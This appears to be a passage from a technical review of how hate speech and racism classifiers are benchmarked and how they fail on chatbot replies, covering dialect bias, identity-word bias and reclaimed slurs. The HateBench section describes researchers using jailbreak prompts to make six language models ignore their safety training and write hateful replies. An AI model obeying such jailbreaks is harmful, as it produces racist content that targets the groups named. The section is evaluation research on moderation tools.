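Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, combined English tweets from 13 hate speech datasets and removed near-duplicates, leaving 83,230 tweets. They fine-tuned four transformers on 12 of the datasets separately (the thirteenth has no harmless tweets), then on the whole pool, and tested every version on held-out tweets from each of the 12. Classifiers tended to do best on test tweets from the dataset they were trained on. One trained on sexist tweets reached a macro-F1 of 87% on its own test set, but 52% on another set also mostly about sexism.

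The best transformer reached an average macro-F1 of 70.7% when trained on the pool, compared with 61.0% when trained on the best single dataset, which supplied 1,147 tweets. Variety accounted for some of this gain, since training on a mixed sample of 1,146 tweets gave 64.0%. But the pool contained training tweets from all 12 datasets, so the 70.7% does not measure how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar text. The only test on unfamiliar text used 171 new tweets, of which only 20 were hateful.

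The hardest test set for classifiers trained on other datasets was about racism, and contains tweets about East Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each transformer, trained on its best single dataset, scored below 20% on it, missing at least three in four of the hateful tweets. Training on the pooled datasets raised the scores to between 49% and 68%. A program that flagged every tweet would also score 49%, because 746 of the 767 test tweets are hateful.

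In a second experiment, the classifiers identified the type of hate. For the "racism" class, which covered ethnicity and immigration, the same transformer reached an F1 of 16.5% after training on HateXplain alone and 72.9% after training on the pool. Three-quarters of the pool's racist tweets came from two datasets, the one about East Asians and one about immigrants and women. HateXplain probably contained little similar text.

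Old benchmarks also lose data over time. Only nine of the 1,972 racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset reached the pool. The rest were probably among the roughly 10,000 tweets, across three datasets, that Twitter no longer supplied.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados published their pooled classifier, which later researchers call TweetHate or Cardiff-RoBERTa. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares it on four benchmarks with LFTW, a classifier trained on DynaHate; Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier; and Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model. The table gives F1 in per cent.

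| Classifier | Kennedy and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues | HateXplain | HateBench (machine-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 71.8 | 73.6 | 63.5 | 75.4 |
| LFTW | 66.7 | 82.3 | 72.4 | 79.4 |
| TweetHate | 68.8 | 90.8 | 71.7 | 82.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 79.9 | 85.3 |

Llama Guard 3 ranks first on two of the four benchmarks but last on Kennedy's. Detoxify ranks first on Kennedy's and last on the other three. TweetHate's 90.8% on Davidson's tweets is partly due to its training data, which included tweets from that set. The training data also included tweets from HateXplain and Kennedy's set, but TweetHate scored much lower on those.

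### What newer methods recover

A developer can recover much of the lost performance by training the classifier on text from the new setting, even if a language model supplies most of the labels. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) tested this in *Self-Train, Then Buy* on Davidson's set, HateXplain and HatEval, which contains tweets about immigrants and women. They trained BERT, a small transformer, on one dataset and adapted it to another, for all six ordered pairs. To adapt it, they used LLaMA-3, a 2024 language model with eight billion parameters, to label texts from the new dataset, and trained BERT on the labels LLaMA-3 gave with at least 85% confidence. They measured ROC AUC, which reflects how well a classifier ranks hateful texts above harmless ones.

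| Extra training on the new dataset | Average ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.672 |
| BERT's own confident labels | 0.647 |
| 200 human labels | 0.765 |
| LLaMA-3's confident labels | 0.861 |
| LLaMA-3's confident labels and 200 human labels | 0.865 |
| 2,000 human labels | 0.891 |
| LLaMA-3's confident labels and 2,000 human labels | 0.899 |

LLaMA-3 scored 0.874, so BERT learned most of what the larger model could do and needs far less computing power to run. Adding the machine labels raised the score by 0.100 with 200 human labels, but by only 0.008 with 2,000. Shubeli and colleagues got as high as 0.914 by choosing more carefully which texts people should label. That figure is optimistic, because they picked the best method for each pair after seeing the test scores. The best single rule gave 0.906.

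These gains may not carry over to a chatbot. On HatEval's official test set, which differs from the researchers' own split of its training data, LLaMA-3 scored 0.763, while the adapted BERT scored only 0.657 or 0.683, even with 2,000 human labels. On HateXplain, 35% of LLaMA-3's confident labels were wrong, and nearly all of those errors were harmless posts labelled as hate. LLaMA-3's pretraining data may also have included the benchmarks. That data is secret, but Shubeli and colleagues repeated the work with OLMo, a model with public training data, and found between a third and three-fifths of the test texts in that data.

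Zhang and colleagues instead trained on machine-written examples balanced across 34 identity groups. This raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, from 70.7% to 78.4% on the four benchmarks in the earlier table. The trained model beat Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from the same model, on three of the four benchmarks. The comparison slightly favors the trained model because the researchers used HateXplain to decide how many of their six automatic judges had to agree before a training text counted as hateful.

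Larger models also performed better on unfamiliar datasets in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025). *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that a language model trained to follow instructions for many hate speech tasks at once often did better than the best fine-tuned transformers, and could handle tasks it had not been trained on.

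### HateBench: replies from six language models

All these results except the HateBench column come mainly from human-written text. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *HATEBENCH* from the output of six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. They used six short prompts, such as "Say something negative about" a group, for each of 34 identity groups. They gave each model each prompt three times unchanged and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training. This produced 11,016 replies.

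Three of the researchers labelled the replies as hate, not hate or a refusal. Two of them read each reply and the third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.846, which is high for this kind of task, though it fell to 0.610 on OPT's often incoherent text. Removing 3,178 refusals left 7,838 replies, 3,641 of them hateful. The researchers then tested eight classifiers, including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation service. The table gives macro-F1, here the average of F1 for hateful and harmless texts. The human-written texts are Kennedy's social media comments.

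| Classifier | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
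| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Every classifier did better overall on the machine-written replies than on the human-written comments, although most had been trained on human-written text. The prompts probably made the task easy. They were requests for something good or something harmful about a named group, and the hateful examples Shen and colleagues print are mostly blunt insults. About 91% of the hateful replies came from the jailbreaks.

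Most classifiers were much worse on GPT-4's replies than on GPT-3.5's. Perspective's score dropped from 0.878 to 0.621, mainly because it flagged harmless text. It correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless replies but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless replies and 17% of GPT-3.5's. OpenAI Moderation flagged one reply that used two swear words to praise women's multitasking. The researchers also suggest that GPT-4's more varied and less natural wording confused the classifiers.

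Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers are less effective on text from newer language models, but the jailbreaks offer a simpler explanation. Both jailbreak prompts required more than two swear words in every sentence, and GPT-4 may have followed this instruction more closely. An ordinary chatbot rarely swears while praising people. TweetHate's score fell only from 0.840 to 0.824, so GPT-4's text was not inherently hard to classify. The result is still a useful warning about classifiers that treat swearing as a sign of hate.

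### Results for racial and ethnic targets

Zhang and colleagues broke down Llama Guard 3's results on HateBench by target. For racial and ethnic groups, its precision was 87.7%, its recall 79.5% and its F1 83.4%. F1 was higher for religion (89.6% overall and 92.8% for Christians) and for citizenship and origin (87.8%), and lower for sexuality (78.3%). Among racial groups, it was particularly low for Native Americans (79.1%) and Asians (80.2%).

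Part of this gap arises because about 36% of the texts about Asians are hateful, compared with 61% of those about Christians. If Llama Guard 3 had its overall error rates on both groups, these shares would give an F1 of about 84% for Asians and 87% for Christians, so they explain only three or four of the roughly 13 points between the groups. The small differences among racial groups are less meaningful because HateBench has only about 80 hateful texts about Asians, so chance alone could easily shift recall by several points.

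Perspective's performance also varied by group in Shen and colleagues' tests. On human-written comments, its lowest F1 was 0.619, for migrant workers. The ranking of groups changed between human-written and machine-written text, so a developer cannot assume that a classifier that works well on racist tweets about a group will work equally well on a chatbot's replies about that group.

HateBench does little to measure how well a classifier detects polite racism. Its annotators labelled a Baichuan2 reply stating that Asians are "known for their hard work and perseverance" as harmless, because the definition they used requires an attack or pejorative or discriminatory language. A chatbot's developer might want a classifier to flag flattering stereotypes, but doing so would lower its score on HateBench. Becker and colleagues cite a newer benchmark, SoftHateBench, which consists of hostile arguments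 that stay within platform rules. Many systems that detect open hate fail on it.

### The 2026 replication

Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBench tests on the original replies and found a similar ranking. TweetHate again came first, with an F1 of 0.844, followed by the old and new versions of OpenAI Moderation at 0.838. Perspective and LFTW were again close behind.

Scores on human-written text were lower in the replication than in the original study, with Perspective scoring 0.484 instead of 0.679. Some of this difference probably comes from how F1 was calculated. The replication's precision and recall match an F1 for hateful texts alone, whereas Shen and colleagues averaged over both classes. F1 for hateful texts alone tends to be lower when they are a minority and higher when they are a majority. That would also explain why Perspective's score on the same GPT-3.5 replies, 72% of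 them hateful, rose from 0.878 to 0.933. It does not explain why Perspective's score on Baichuan2's replies, which were fairly evenly split, fell from 0.855 to 0.709.

Thresholds also made a large difference. The original paper did not state any, so Becker and colleagues inferred them from the published scores and then looked for better ones. TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify had almost the same F1 over a wide range of thresholds. Perspective and the new OpenAI Moderation needed more careful tuning, and HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain did well only within a narrow range. The replication used the threshold that gave each classifier its highest F1 on the test texts. A developer who has to choose a threshold before seeing the test labels would probably get lower scores.

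Becker and colleagues also tested the classifiers on their new set of replies, which GPT-5-mini had labelled. OpenAI Moderation scored highest, with an F1 of 0.891, perhaps because the labels also came from an OpenAI model. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful replies. GPT-4 had produced 321 in the original study, but neither jailbreak worked on it any longer.

For those three models, F1 for hateful text is useless. It can be written as

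F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of hateful texts flagged, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. If there are no hateful texts, TP and FN are both zero. A classifier that wrongly flags one of GPT-4's 699 harmless replies then gets an F1 of 0, the same as a classifier that flags all 699. A classifier that flags none has no F1, because the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. The only thing a developer can measure on these replies is the share wrongly flagged. Becker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that classifiers perform worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5", and for GPT-5 their data cannot support that.

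Six simple prompts and two old jailbreaks drew no replies from these models that GPT-5-mini labelled as hate, but the models may still produce racist replies. To test a classifier's recall on a well-behaved model, a developer needs racist replies from another source, and they should resemble the model's own style.

### What a developer can do with a ranking

A benchmark ranks classifiers on one kind of text, using one definition of hateful language and one mix of hateful and harmless examples. TweetHate still led on HateBench when other researchers repeated the test, so it is a reasonable first choice for catching blunt insults in machine-written text. But the best classifier varied across the four benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. A developer should therefore shortlist two or three classifiers and compare them on labelled replies from the actual chatbot.

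A developer cannot tell from a benchmark score alone how many flags will be right in use, because racist replies are much rarer there than in the benchmark. On HateBench, TweetHate caught 81% of the hateful replies and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. If 1% of a chatbot's replies were racist, about nine in ten flags would be wrong at the same error rates.

A classifier can also score high because its training data included some of the test sentences. OpenAI Moderation reached an F1 of 0.999 on HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, and Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it on some of them.

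### Perspective API: an instrument that moved

Researchers can only compare benchmark results from different years if the classifier has stayed the same, and Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, has changed over time. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training text in 29, so they sometimes used it to evaluate models whose training data had been filtered with it.

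Perspective returns a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for narrower categories such as "identity attack". Jigsaw normalised the scores against a sample in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% probability of toxicity in that sample, it would mean only about 2% in a setting where 1% of texts are toxic. Many researchers nonetheless treated 0.5 or 0.7 as a natural cut-off. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text (about 80 words), a limit missing from its documentation. Chatbot replies are often longer than this.

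Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving version numbers or announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether language models continue them in a toxic way. Its makers had scored the prompts with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% drop, although the two counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts changed from harmless to toxic.

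They also rescored the replies of 37 language models in HELM, a public comparison that was then about six months old. The share of replies scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking, where less toxic models place higher. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its replies were the same. The new scores may well have been more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective partly to fix known faults. But anyone who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score would have mistaken a change in Perspective for a difference between the models.

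Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says demand for a standalone tool has fallen now that AI has advanced, and offers no help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new chatbot replies or check old results. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers can still compare a replacement with it on those texts.

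Hartmann and colleagues argue that no existing classifier both has a fixed, citable version and states clearly what it measures. Detoxify's weights are public, but it was trained on Jigsaw's labels and so shares their vague definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI Moderation for offering only a "latest" version that may change, although Becker and colleagues used a dated one. A developer tracking a chatbot's racism over several years should keep a copy of an open classifier, record its threshold, and save every reply it scores, so that both old and new replies can be scored again when a better classifier becomes available.

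## Tests for errors tied to dialect, identity words and reclaimed slurs

A classifier can do well on a benchmark and still make most of its mistakes on one kind of text, such as harmless sentences that name an ethnic group. Researchers look for such errors by comparing the scores it gives to texts that differ in only one feature, or by writing a separate batch of sentences to test each thing it should be able to do.

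### Swapping the group name

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "You can report anyone who calls your Black colleagues lazy." The invented logistic regression classifier described earlier adds its constant of −2.0 to the weights for "report" (−0.6), "black" (0.9) and "lazy" (2.2). Changing only the group name gives these results at a threshold of 0.5:

| Group named | z | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
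| Black | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Asian | 0.3 | 0.57 | Yes |
| French | −0.4 | 0.40 | No |

None of the three replies is racist, so the classifier makes two false positives. Only the group name changed, so it must have caused the difference. Over many sentences, researchers can calculate each group's excess error:

excess error = (1/N) × Σ (e − average e for the other groups)

N is the number of sentences, and e is 1 if the classifier mislabels the version about the given group and 0 otherwise. For this one sentence, the excess error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for "Black" and 0 − 1 = −1 for "French".

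Swapping identity words in a sentence is a fair test only if the correct label stays the same after the swap. A sentence comparing people to monkeys repeats an old racist insult if it is about Black people, but may be a mild joke if it is about the French. Someone therefore has to check the label of every version.

### HateCheck and its 29 tests

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published 3,728 short English texts that test classifiers for 29 abilities. They chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Most of the texts come from templates, many with a slot for one of seven groups, including Black people, immigrants and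 Muslims.

The researchers tested Perspective's "identity attack" score and two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson's 2017 dataset of tweets and one on Founta's. The table shows the percentage of texts each classifier labelled correctly.

| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
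| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Neutral statements naming a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Positive statements naming a group | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rebuttals that quote hate | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| All hateful texts | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 |
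| All harmless texts | Not hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 |

Both BERT models had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on held-out tweets from their own datasets. That score did not reveal that one of them would flag four in five neutral statements such as "I live with two Muslims". A fourth system, the commercial filter SiftNinja, labelled 87% of the harmless texts correctly, but only because it flagged few texts of any kind, including only 9% of the hateful ones.

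Some small language models make some of the same errors. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 mislabelled 8% of the neutral statements, but 94% of the rebuttals that quote hate and 71% of the reclaimed slurs. These figures are averaged over several definitions of hate speech in the prompt.

Current models score far higher than Perspective on HateCheck. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran the test on four of them in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and harmless texts, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966, compared with 0.69 for Perspective, calculated from its results in the table. MiniMax, the lowest scorer, flagged 27 of the 173 rebuttals that quote hate. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still treated the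 quoted words as objectionable.

Wang and Song also calculated excess errors on the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups. None of the four models missed significantly more hateful statements about Black people or Muslims than about the other groups. The miss rate for statements about women was higher by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek. Hy4 also missed more statements about immigrants, by 2.9 points. Hy4 treated "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as a comment on policy.

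The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists race and national origin among the protected characteristics but not immigration status. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its output for some of the new misses included the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. A developer writing a policy against racism should therefore name immigrants, Roma, Jews and any other group whose inclusion a reader might question.

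GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the shared templates, which contain no reclaimed slurs, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Wang and Song conclude that such gaps mostly reflect what the test contains. That seems right, but the remaining 3.6 points need another explanation, and 96 harmless templates are too few to measure the gap well.

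A high score on HateCheck shows that a classifier avoids some simple errors, but little more. The test's texts average nine words, Black people are the only racial group in its templates, and it has been public since 2020, so newer models may have trained on it. Tests in other languages are even more limited. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

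### Words that name a group

Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, was among the first to measure identity-word bias. Early versions of its toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, a pointwise mutual information of 2.6. The figure was 1.0 for "muslim" and 0.2 for "black", so this dataset linked toxicity much more strongly to sexuality than to race. A dataset collected by searching for racial slurs could easily link it more strongly to race.

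The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that comments containing each affected word were toxic no more often than other comments of similar length. They tested the resulting classifier on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything". ROC AUC on these sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while on ordinary comments it barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages lowered the template score to 0.946, so extra data alone did not produce the gain.

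The template test pools sentences about all the groups because testing each group separately would not show whether a classifier scores one group's sentences too high. Dixon and colleagues simulate a classifier with an AUC of 0.93 on comments containing "tall", and the same on those containing "average" or "short". On the combined comments, its AUC is only 0.79, because it gives all comments containing "short" a higher score. A racism classifier with this fault would rank replies about each ethnic group quite well, but no single threshold would suit all the groups.

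Balancing the training data with encyclopaedia passages takes few resources and is probably still worth doing. However, the developer must know which words to balance, and these passages contain few slurs and little informal speech.

### African American English

Dialect is harder to test because researchers usually don't know who wrote a tweet. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) used a collection of tweets from which a statistical model had learned which words were common in neighbourhoods with many Black or many white residents. They selected 1.1 million tweets by users whose language the model mostly associated with Black residents ("Black-aligned") and 14.5 million by users whose language it mostly associated with white residents ("white-aligned"). They then trained a logistic regression classifier on each of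 five Twitter datasets and compared how often each classifier flagged the two groups of tweets.

| Training data and label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Davidson (2017), hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson (2017), offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
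| Founta, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| A harassment dataset | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The fifth dataset, which feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled, gave similar results. The classifier flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones, and flagged almost nothing as racist.

Nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets, so a higher flag rate does not prove that the extra flags were wrong. The two groups also used different words. A form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many Black speakers use casually, appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on Founta's data flagged more than 90% of the tweets containing it from each group as hate speech. This word accounts for about two-fifths of that classifier's gap in hate speech flags, and a similar share for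 the classifier trained on Davidson's 2017 data. The rest must come from other differences in vocabulary or subject.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) came closer to measuring errors because it also tested classifiers on tweets that annotators had labelled. A neural network trained on Davidson's 2017 tweets flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. With Founta's data, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. In a separate set of tweets by users who had stated their race, the classifier trained on Davidson's data rated tweets by African Americans as offensive about 1.5 times as often as those by white people.

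Sap and colleagues also report that Perspective gave the greeting "What's up, bro!" a toxicity score of 7%, but gave "Wussup" followed by the "-a" form of the n-word a score of 90%. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, but replacing "him" with "his ass", which means the same in African American English, raised the score to 95%.

The evidence of dialect bias is weaker for labels closer to racism. The network trained on Davidson's tweets wrongly labelled 0.8% of tweets in African American English as hate speech, compared with 3.8% of white-aligned tweets. In the table above, the only label for racism shows no bias against Black-aligned tweets, but that classifier had learned mainly from anti-Muslim tweets and flagged hardly anything. A classifier trained specifically to detect racism might have a smaller dialect problem than a toxicity classifier, but this would need testing, particularly if the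 training set contains many slurs.

Some of the bias comes from annotators. Sap and colleagues had three groups of annotators judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the dialect group and 30.1% for the race group. Only the race group differed significantly from the first group when asked whether the tweet offended them personally.

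About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the labels for the same text changed. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document the annotation for Perspective, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of the annotators, their instructions and the texts. They also cite a finding that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, so the choice of language can matter even more than dialect.

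### Attempts to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell annotators about dialect, but the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this can encourage their prejudices. The other remedies keep the existing tweets and change how the classifier learns from them.

Reweighting makes training examples count for less if they contain pairs of neighbouring words that are strongly linked to a label. The survey reports that this reduced bias against Black-aligned tweets for every toxicity label in models trained on Waseem and Hovy's data and on Davidson's.

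Adversarial training adds a second program that predicts a tweet's dialect from the numbers the classifier uses to represent it. Training adjusts those numbers so that the classifier can still predict toxicity but the second program cannot predict dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses this method for African American English, because a classifier can learn and exaggerate a link between dialect and abuse even when every label is correct. According to the survey, the method works when the same words are linked to both dialect and toxicity. But a classifier that learns to ignore a slur because Black speakers often use it may miss the same slur in an insult.

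Relabelling corrects the training data itself. In one version, GPT-3 translated tweets from African American English into white-aligned English so that researchers could correct labels that had depended on dialect. This method depends on the translation preserving each tweet's meaning. A reclaimed slur may have no equivalent that keeps both its friendly tone and its history, and if the model softened an insult, the new label would be wrong.

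A lower flag rate on African American English is weak evidence that these methods work unless the classifier's recall on racist text stays about the same. Most of the experiments also use software that infers dialect from word choice, so they measure bias against tweets containing certain words, which is only roughly the same as bias against Black writers.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are those that members of the targeted group use to express pride or belonging. HateCheck has 81 texts with reclaimed slurs, and results varied greatly by word. On the 19 texts containing the "-a" form of the n-word, the BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets was right 89.5% of the time, while Perspective and the BERT model trained on Founta's tweets were always wrong. The two BERT models have the same design, but Davidson's annotators had a separate "offensive" label, which the researchers counted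 as not hateful. This probably explains much of the difference.

HateCheck's reclaimed uses are clear by design, but those in real posts often aren't. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word (a slur against women). Members of the targeted communities labelled them, with six people judging each n-word post. The annotators barely agreed on what kind of reclamation a post showed if its author belonged to the group. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 for the n-word, and merging the two kinds of reclamation into one label lowered it to −0.03.

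The annotators also said whether a moderation system should report each post, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. For the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who would report a post by an average of 0.42 when the author was assumed to be a member and 0.14 when the author was assumed to be an outsider. Perspective therefore scored these posts much as the annotators would have judged them if an outsider had written them. It scored no n-word post below 0.40, and one of its largest errors was on a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname.

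Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same 300 posts to audit eight newer systems, with Perspective for comparison. They paired four moderation systems with general-purpose models and converted every system's output to "reclaimed" or "derogatory", counting a flag as "derogatory" for systems that only flag harmful text. The last column compares F1 for reclaimed uses.

| Moderation system | General-purpose model | Higher F1 |
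|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, slightly |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 | Llama Guard 3, by 0.01 |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | ShieldGemma |
| WildGuard | WildChat | WildChat |

Specialised training for moderation gave no consistent advantage. Cohen's kappa between the systems and the annotators' majority labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI Moderation were more accurate, and only with extra definitions in the prompt.

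WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one, which gave it an F1 of zero. Its developers built it mainly to judge chatbot prompts and replies, whereas the audit tested it on standalone social media posts. The result shows that WildGuard is useless for moderating such posts, but it is weak evidence of how WildGuard would judge a chatbot reply that explains a slur.

The kappas for the n-word are also hard to interpret. If six annotators agree no better than chance, their majority label is close to arbitrary, and even a classifier that understood the word perfectly would score near zero. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group when they answered, but the systems' basic prompts did not mention this, so some of the apparent misunderstanding may just be missing information.

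Chance and Chang then gave more guidance to the systems that accept instructions. Most received a prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume an in-group author. F1 rose for GPT-4o, OpenAI Moderation and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. The models' explanations began to repeat the words of the definitions, whichever label the models assigned.

The researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mostly because ShieldGemma became more lenient. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Leniency raises F1 when most of the posts are reclaimed uses, and a program that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74.

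Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have fixed outputs, so the researchers could not steer them with a new prompt. For context-dependent language, Chance and Chang recommend sending posts to human reviewers and involving the affected communities. That advice is sensible for a social network, but human review is too slow for a chatbot that has to answer within seconds.

### What carries over to a chatbot's replies

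A chatbot belongs to no ethnic group, so it cannot greet a user with the n-word to express solidarity as a Black speaker might. A developer can reasonably forbid the greeting even if the user talks that way. The hardest question in the audit is whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets, so auditors rarely need to ask it when the chatbot is speaking as itself. They do need to ask it when a user wants help with a poem, a song or dialogue in a novel, because those words belong to a character or to the user.

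Quoting and discussing slurs will be much more common. Users ask what a word means, why a song contains it, or how to report a colleague who said it. HateCheck's quoted rebuttals come closest to these cases, and current models handle most of them correctly. The audit also tested whether models could identify how each slur was used, from eight categories such as quotation, counterspeech and discussion of the word itself. Even with definitions, the best model was right only 41% of the time. The annotators often disagreed on this question too, though a long chatbot reply usually makes its purpose clearer than a tweet does.

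Identity-word bias carries over fully to chatbot replies, because a chatbot can hardly discuss racism without naming groups. Dialect bias could also affect them, even though chatbots mostly write standard English, because a classifier often needs to read the user's message to judge the reply. It may then flag a harmless answer because the question was in African American English. No experiment described here tested for this error.

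A developer could check for all these errors with pairs like the following.

| What changes | Pair to compare | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Group name | The same advice about discrimination against Black and Chinese tenants | Same label |
| User's dialect | The same question in African American and standard English, each with the same reply | Same label |
| Use of a slur | The chatbot insults someone with it, or explains its history | Racist, then not racist |
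| Whose words they are | The chatbot calls the user by a slur, or quotes a Black poet who used it | Set by the policy, then not racist |

Using more pairs makes the estimate more precise. With 325 hateful templates, Wang and Song estimated DeepSeek's excess at 4.4 points, with a range of 2.3 to 6.6. Tests should include at least as many harmless templates, because nearly all of a chatbot's output is harmless.

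## Real traffic and public incidents

Researchers chose or wrote most of the test texts described so far, and a large share of them are hateful. Racist text is rare in real traffic, which changes the share of a classifier's flags that are correct. Researchers can measure such rates from a random sample of real messages, but not from public incidents. The incidents do show how a chatbot came to produce racist text and whether a classifier could have stopped it.

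### A day on Twitter

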